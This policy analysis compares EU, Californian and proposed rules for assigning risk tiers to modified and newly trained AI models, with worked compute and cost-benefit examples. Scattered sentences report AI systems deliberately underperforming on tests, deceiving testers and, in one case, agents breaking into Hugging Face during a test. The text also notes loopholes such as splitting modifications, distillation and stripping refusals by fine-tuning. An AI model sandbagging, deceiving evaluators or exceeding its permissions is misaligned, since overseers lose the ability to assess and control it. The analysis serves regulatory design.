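Different rules apply when someone other than the provider changes the model. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

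For example, if an original model has 500 billion weights and is trained on 10 trillion fragments of text, its training compute is 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is 10²⁵ operations.

| Text used by the modifier | Compute for the modification | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion fragments | 3 × 10²² | 0.1% | No |
| 3 trillion fragments | 9 × 10²⁴ | 30% | No |
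| 4 trillion fragments | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

The number of weights cancels out, so the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training on the same text takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, and a fixed threshold would treat the two differently.

The company in the last row has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. Its general documentation only has to cover the modification. The company in the middle row avoids these duties, but perhaps only because its estimate is too low. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent, so its true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the one-third threshold.

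If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For an original with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company in the middle row would then count as a new provider only because it lacked a figure that the original developer has. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the figure, and developers can spare their customers some work by publishing it.

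It can also be unclear who the modifier is. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, the developer still controls the weights, which the Commission considers an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises a later set of AI Office answers on the same question, in which duties can shift with the level of modification and with who controls the resulting system.

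### Several small modifications in a row

The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications. Suppose five companies in turn each add 4 × 10²⁴ operations to the same original model. Each addition equals 13 per cent of the original compute. As a percentage of the compute in the version each company received, the additions fall from 13 per cent for the first company to 9 per cent for the fifth. The final model has had 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training, two-thirds more than the original, but none of the five companies becomes a provider.

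If the Commission added the modifications together, the third company's changes would take the total past a third of the original. That company might reasonably object that it had done only a third of the work and knew little about the rest. The objection fails if one company made all the changes, because accepting it would let a company avoid the rule by dividing a large modification into small ones.

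A fair rule would add up all the changes one company makes to a model. When different companies modify a model in turn, somebody should compare the newest version with the last classified version. The history of the all-metal hip replacement shows what can happen when reviewers compare each product only with the one before it.

### What the compute count misses

The one-third threshold is far too high to catch the removal of safeguards. Someone modifying the original model in the table would need to use more than 3.3 trillion fragments to exceed it. A hundred examples of 1,000 fragments each, repeated ten times, come to one million fragments, less than a three-millionth of that amount.

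It would also miss DeepSeek's use of R1. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 fragments each, they contained 4 billion fragments. The Llama model with 70 billion weights had already learned from about 15 trillion, so the new training used about 0.03 per cent as much text. Yet DeepSeek reported large improvements in mathematics.

Training a new model from scratch on another model's outputs gives a different calculation. When a provider adds up a model's compute, the European Commission doesn't count the training of the larger model it imitates. It does count the computing used to generate private training data, including data the provider throws away. Suppose the 500-billion-weight model writes 5 trillion fragments to train a model with 20 billion weights. Writing text takes about two operations per weight per fragment, so the count is:

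- 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 5 × 10²⁴ operations to write the text
- 6 × 2 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations to train the smaller model.

The total is 5.6 × 10²⁴, so the smaller model is below the threshold of 10²⁵, although the model it imitates is well above it. If the provider published the generated text, the compute used to generate it would no longer count, and the total would fall to 6 × 10²³. The Commission excludes public generated data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. That reason is practical, but the exclusion lets a provider lower its count without making the model less capable.

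### State laws in the United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ of fine-tuning totals 1.1 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model. If the law counted only pretraining, it would miss models that gain much of their ability afterwards.

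SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third test. Its duties apply to developers that have themselves used, or plan to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore has no duties under the law, even if it removes every safeguard.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't put a number on "substantially", so the developer has to judge whether an update needs a new report. How developers make that judgment could matter outside California, since *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

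### Judging a model by its behaviour

Compute measures how much work went into changing a model, which may be a poor guide to the change's effect. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the behaviour of the original and modified models. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The European Commission (2025) says it belongs to a series that informed the guidelines, although the guidelines adopted compute as the measure.

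Their preferred method gives each version a level in four broad cognitive domains, one of which covers logical reasoning. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explain how to measure these levels with questions that experts or software have rated by the abilities they demand. The difference between the versions is the sum of the changes in each domain:

Distance = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|

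Here *a* is the original model's level in a domain and *b* is the modified model's. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the modified version counts as a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't suggest a threshold, because they consider that a policy choice.

This measure can handle a chain of modifications. Suppose the original is at level 3.0 in every domain and the threshold is 0.6. One company raises the first domain to 3.4, a distance of 0.4. Another then raises the first domain to 3.7 and the second to 3.2, a further distance of 0.5. Neither change exceeds the threshold, but the final version is 0.9 away from the original. As long as each domain keeps moving in the same direction, a regulator can add up the reported steps without testing the original again. If a later change reverses an earlier one, the sum overstates the distance from the original.

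Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest change in any domain, but they preferred the sum because it includes every domain and adds up over successive changes. For a tier based on danger, the largest change is more informative, just as a model's highest score is a better guide than its average. A modification that raises all four domains by 0.15 has a distance of 0.6, while one that raises a single domain by 0.5 has a distance of 0.5. The second modification has the smaller distance but is more likely to take the model past a dangerous threshold.

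### Comparing individual answers

Two versions can have the same overall ability and still get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe another measure that compares their answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each question has four options and each version answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly. Two unrelated models would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of questions. They would choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 1 per cent, so they would agree by chance on about 65 per cent. If the two versions agree on 90 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as unrelated models would.

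The full version of the measure uses the probability a model gives to each option, which carries more information than its final answer. But it can give identical models a low similarity score. A model that gives 80 per cent to the correct option on every question, and divides the rest evenly among the other options, has a similarity of 0 with an exact copy. A regulator would therefore need to compare the original model with itself before choosing a threshold.

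Pacchiardi and colleagues think this measure is better for finding narrow changes, because testers can choose questions from one field. They still prefer the four broad domains for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, since covering everything with individual questions would take a huge number of tests. They acknowledge that the broad measure won't detect improvement on only a few specific tasks. This is a serious limitation for a tier based on danger.

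Testing every modified model would also be a burden. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to find indicators that are easier to measure. For example, researchers could compress several models by different amounts, measure how their abilities change, and see whether the amount of compression predicts the change. Each method would need its own study, because some kinds of fine-tuning achieve more than others with the same compute. The Commission set the one-third threshold without this kind of evidence, because it expected that so much extra training would significantly change a model.

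### The two approaches on the same cases

| Case | EU guidelines | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | One model | One model, if testers compare the weights without the outside safeguards |
| Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview | One model | Not clear from ten runs each |
| Astra with two harnesses | One model | One model, since the weights are the same |
| Llama 2-Chat without its refusals | No new provider | Probably little change in broad abilities |
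| Llama trained on R1's examples | No new provider | Possibly a new model, because its reasoning improved |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | One model, if they all ran on the same weights | One model, on the same condition |

The behavioural test works better for distillation, where a little training can add a lot of ability. It works no better for removing refusals unless testers also measure what a model is willing to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies to the comparison but leave the method for later work. For open-weight models, a simpler solution is to assume from the start that somebody will remove the refusals.

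Neither approach treats a better harness or a group of agents as a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues explicitly exclude tools and multiple copies because these leave the underlying model unchanged. That is a sensible definition of a model, but a regulator that retested only new models would miss gains from a better harness or from agents working together.

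## Proposals for treating a new AI model before it has a tier

Researchers, campaigners and companies have proposed four main default rules for new AI models: bar a model until someone approves it, start it one tier up, give it its predecessor's tier, or forecast its tier before training. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

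### Barred until approved

The strictest proposals come from people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI so much more capable than people that it could destroy humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers that outcome likely with present methods, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It has different rules for three ranges of training compute:

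- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without oversight.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse.
- Above 10²⁴, governments must ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Governments would presume that anyone who exceeded these limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence. The drafters chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, though they would rather limit the abilities themselves. Inspectors would approve only training techniques on an agreed list, to guard against new methods that produce more capable models with the same compute.

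The limits are low. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The drafters estimated that 50 to 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says governments probably won't adopt the treaty straight away, and suggests smaller steps first, such as the United States and China notifying each other of major training runs.

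Other drafts have similar bans but set them at different levels of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, has a "moratorium threshold" above which countries may not develop AI, and a "danger threshold" that triggers regulation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared several proposals and found that the compute at which rules begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Tolga Bilge's proposal would allow only a joint international laboratory to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, while a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI would not regulate a model that small. Scholefield and her co-authors prefer supervision to a ban. Their treaty would require audits of developers above a compute threshold and let a network of public AI safety institutes pause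 development if the risks were unacceptable.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) also proposes a hard cap on compute. Its *Appendixes* set the cap at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model. Below the cap, a model's tier depends on how many of three traits it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. An earlier version, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. It puts OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, in tier 2.

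A developer must register a tier 2 model before training it, and needs approval of its safety plan before training a tier 3 model. But nobody can be sure which traits a model will have until after training. If a developer expects a model to have two of the traits and it turns out to have all three, the developer will have trained a tier 3 model without approval. The compute cap avoids this problem because developers can count compute in advance.

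Any rule that bars a model until someone approves it must also specify what evidence is enough for approval. As Scholefield and colleagues report, Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe, but acknowledge that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that its tests can't certify a model as safe. A model that must stay in the strictest tier until someone proves it safe could therefore stay there forever. A regulator who wants the strict treatment to be temporary should publish the tests a model must pass to leave that tier.

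### Milder starting points

Toh and Jain propose tiers that determine who may use a model. Tier 1 is for learning and is open to almost anyone, tier 2 is for researchers and businesses, and tier 3 is for vetted organisations. A regulator bases a model's tier on the purpose the developer declares, but chooses a higher tier if the model's capability, autonomy or field of use calls for one. If the developer hasn't shown that the model meets its tier's safety requirements, the regulator either allows only the narrowest access within that tier or moves the model up one tier "until the evidence is supplied".

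This gives the developer a good reason to supply evidence, with less burden than starting every model in the top tier. But one requirement is that safeguards survive attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. Open-weight models usually don't meet it, so a strict regulator would move most of them from tier 2 to tier 3, where developers can't publish weights. Toh and Jain want to allow some open weights in tier 2, so they would need a different requirement for those models.

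Developers more often compare the new model with an earlier one. The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice in which a developer can clear a new model by showing either that it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as a model with adequate safeguards and will have the same safeguards.

If the new model is better than every earlier one, whether it needs more testing depends on how close it is to a threshold. Suppose the threshold on a biology test is 70. A rise from 40 to 45 may need no further testing, but a rise from 64 to 69 calls for deeper tests. The Forum advises developers to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

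Comparisons can also miss new kinds of ability. A model that can watch laboratory work through a camera might help an attacker more than its predecessor did, even if it scores lower on written questions. The Forum wants experts to assess such abilities separately. An unexpectedly low score also warrants investigation, since the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

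Caputo and colleagues propose forecasting a model's tier before pretraining, then revising the forecast at checkpoints, after pretraining, after post-training (fine-tuning and other later training), and when circumstances change after release. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, would start when training starts. The developer could use the pretraining period to prepare others, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A checkpoint can reveal that the forecast was too low, although it can't show what the finished model will do.

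### When strict treatment is worth it

The calculation for new chemicals can also help an official choose between two tiers for a new AI model. Let *p* be the probability that it belongs in the higher tier, *H* the harm expected if the official wrongly puts it in the lower tier, and *D* the cost of restricting it needlessly, including the benefits its users miss. Strict treatment is better when its expected cost, (1 − *p*) × *D*, is lower than that of lax treatment, *p* × *H*, which means

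*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

If a month's needless delay costs $50 million and wrongly lax treatment would lead to $2 billion of harm, the break-even probability is 50 ÷ 2,050, or about 2.4 per cent. Small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer:

| *p* | *H* | Break-even | Cost of lax treatment | Cost of strict treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 billion | 2.4% | $100 million | $47.5 million | Strict |
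| 2% | $2 billion | 2.4% | $40 million | $49 million | Lax |
| 5% | $500 million | 9.1% | $25 million | $47.5 million | Lax |
| 20% | $2 billion | 2.4% | $400 million | $40 million | Strict |

Probably no one could tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance for a new model, but mistakes near the break-even point cost little. Wrongly choosing strict treatment in the second row costs only $9 million more than lax treatment, while wrongly choosing lax treatment in the last row costs $360 million more than strict treatment. An official who thinks 2 and 20 per cent are equally likely should use the average, 11 per cent, and choose strict treatment.

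The calculation is less useful when *H* is enormous. If *H* is $10 trillion, the break-even probability is about 1 in 200,000, and no test can show that the probability for a powerful new model is below that. MIRI's drafters think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. Someone who thinks extinction is a realistic outcome will want strict treatment for nearly every large model, while someone who doesn't may choose lax treatment after seeing the same test results. They disagree about what a dangerous model could do, so more tests of the new model won't settle it.

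*D* is also hard to estimate. Caputo and colleagues want to count the benefits of AI eventually, but they recommend concentrating on harm until researchers can measure benefits better. I think a rough estimate of the benefits is better than none, because following that recommendation literally sets *D* at zero, and the formula then favours strict treatment for any model with any chance of being dangerous.

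Officials can also choose an intermediate treatment. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who add safeguards in advance and release a model to a limited group while detailed tests continue. If this costs $10 million when it proves needless and prevents 80 per cent of the $2 billion harm, it has the lowest expected cost for any *p* between about 0.6 and 9 per cent, so the official no longer has to decide whether *p* is 2 or 5 per cent.

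The developer may make a different choice because it bears most of the cost of delay and little of the harm. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the $2 billion, its own break-even probability is 50 ÷ 250, or 20 per cent. For any *p* between 2.4 and 20 per cent, lax treatment is better for the developer and worse for society as a whole.

Aguirre's liability rule would narrow this gap. By default, the developer of a highly general, capable and autonomous model would have to pay for any harm the model did, even if the developer had been careful. To return to ordinary liability, the developer would need an agency or an accredited auditor to approve its case that the model was, for example, weak, narrow or provably safe. This default is useful because it gives the developer a reason to produce evidence but lets it keep working in the meantime. But a company can't pay more than it has, so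 liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer plans a successor to a model in tier 2 of a four-tier scale. It forecasts that the new model will also be in tier 2, starts pretraining in January, and sees the scores it expected at a halfway checkpoint. Post-training then teaches the model to reason for longer. On 1 May, quick tests show a jump in hacking ability, and the developer's staff start using the model to write code the same day. Deeper tests put it in tier 3 on 15 May. The table shows the model's tier under each rule. A barred model starts in tier 4.

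| Stage | Strictest tier first | One tier up | Predecessor's tier | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining begins | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Halfway checkpoint | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Quick tests, 1 May | 4 | 3 | 2, pending deeper tests | 3 |
| Deeper tests, 15 May | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Starting in the strictest tier would delay or prevent the training of a model that didn't belong there. The forecast and the comparison both leave the weights with tier 2 security until May. The model gained its hacking ability only in post-training, but a thief who stole the weights in April could do similar post-training. The security of the weights should therefore match the capabilities the model could gain, so starting one tier up is the best of the four rules for protecting against theft.

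Toh and Jain designed their tiers to control who outside the developer can use a model. The tiers would not affect this model before its release unless a regulator extended them to training and in-house use.

Filters against misuse by amateurs can wait until the two weeks of in-house use are over, because such misuse usually requires a wide release, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. But a model can act without permission or deceive its testers before then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test and had no customer directing them. The Forum suggests that when early tests show a large jump in capability, developers may limit access to essential teams until safeguards and monitoring are ready. In this example, the higher tier should apply to in-house use from 1 May, since waiting for the deeper tests would leave the least understood model with the old precautions.

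All four rules give the same tier at release. The form of release still matters, because a developer can withdraw or change a model it hosts but can't recall published weights. Waiting two weeks for tests costs about $25 million at the rate in the calculation above. If publishing the weights of a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm, the wait is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1.2 per cent. The Forum suggests treating test results as valid for only a limited time after release, because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model.

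### Objections

Strict defaults delay useful models for people who need them. The Forum reports that, with current methods, automated comparisons take days and tests for specific dangerous abilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks. That is a modest delay for a product that took months to build. Delay is a much stronger objection to MIRI's draft, which could halt the most advanced training for decades.

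A country with strict rules might also fall behind its rivals. The Future of Life Institute argues that any lead would be short-lived, because an uncontrollable AI would threaten the country that built it more than any adversary would. That argument doesn't cover a model that its developer can control but criminals can misuse, since a rival country could benefit from such a model for years. MIRI proposes binding the United States and China to the same limits, which would work better but requires an agreement that neither government has signed.

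Testing costs give large firms an advantage. If testing a new model costs $5 million, that is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 25 per cent for one that takes in $20 million. Exempting small models reduces this advantage, and most of the proposals do so in some way. Some developers also skip detailed tests for models below a compute threshold, except for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

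The predecessor rule is biased against newcomers, which have no earlier model to compare with. A regulator could let them compare their model with any classified model, including a competitor's. The regulator would have to run the tests itself or standardise them, since developers often run and score the same benchmark differently. A start-up with a very capable model would still face the full cost of testing. That seems right, because the danger doesn't depend on the size of the company.

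A developer could avoid full assessments by releasing many improvements that are each too small to trigger one. The remedy, as with successive modifications by different companies, is to compare each version with the last fully tested one. Some developers also set a maximum time between full assessments. Together, these measures mostly address this problem.

Developers can also keep compute counts low by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Under European rules, the 20-billion-weight model in the previous section counted as 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Keep the Future Human would add the 3 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the larger model, for a total of about 3.6 × 10²⁵. This closes the loophole, but it also makes a weak imitation of a large model look as dangerous as the original. The combined count is therefore better for deciding whether to test a model than for choosing its final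 tier.

A shortage of evaluators can keep new models waiting in the strictest tier. Suppose a public institute has 20 testers who each work 46 weeks a year, and a full assessment takes five of them two weeks. The institute can do 92 full assessments a year. If 300 new models arrive in a year and each must stay in the strictest tier until it has a full assessment, more than 200 will still be waiting at the end of the year. If the institute first uses one tester-week per model for a quick comparison, it has time left for 62 full assessments, which is enough if no more than about one model in five needs a full assessment.

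Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to give private auditors the routine benchmark tests and reserve the most sensitive assessments for public bodies whose staff have security clearance. This would shorten the queue, but there would still be too few people who can judge whether the few most capable models would help someone build a weapon.

None of the proposals deals well with a developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights before any review. Toh and Jain expect tiers to make leaks and unreviewed releases rarer and more expensive, but not to end them.

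*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that governments can't stop people from using open models that already exist, but proposes banning any further training of those models that uses more than 10²³ operations. The ban might prevent large improvements. However, someone could still train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly 240 billion tokens of text within that limit, far more than it takes to remove the model's refusals.

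A default rule can still reduce the danger if it applies before publication, because a developer that has to wait for a test can't release the weights by mistake. Once the weights are public, moving the model to a higher tier won't get them back, so governments would then do better to test the model quickly and warn the people it could be used against.
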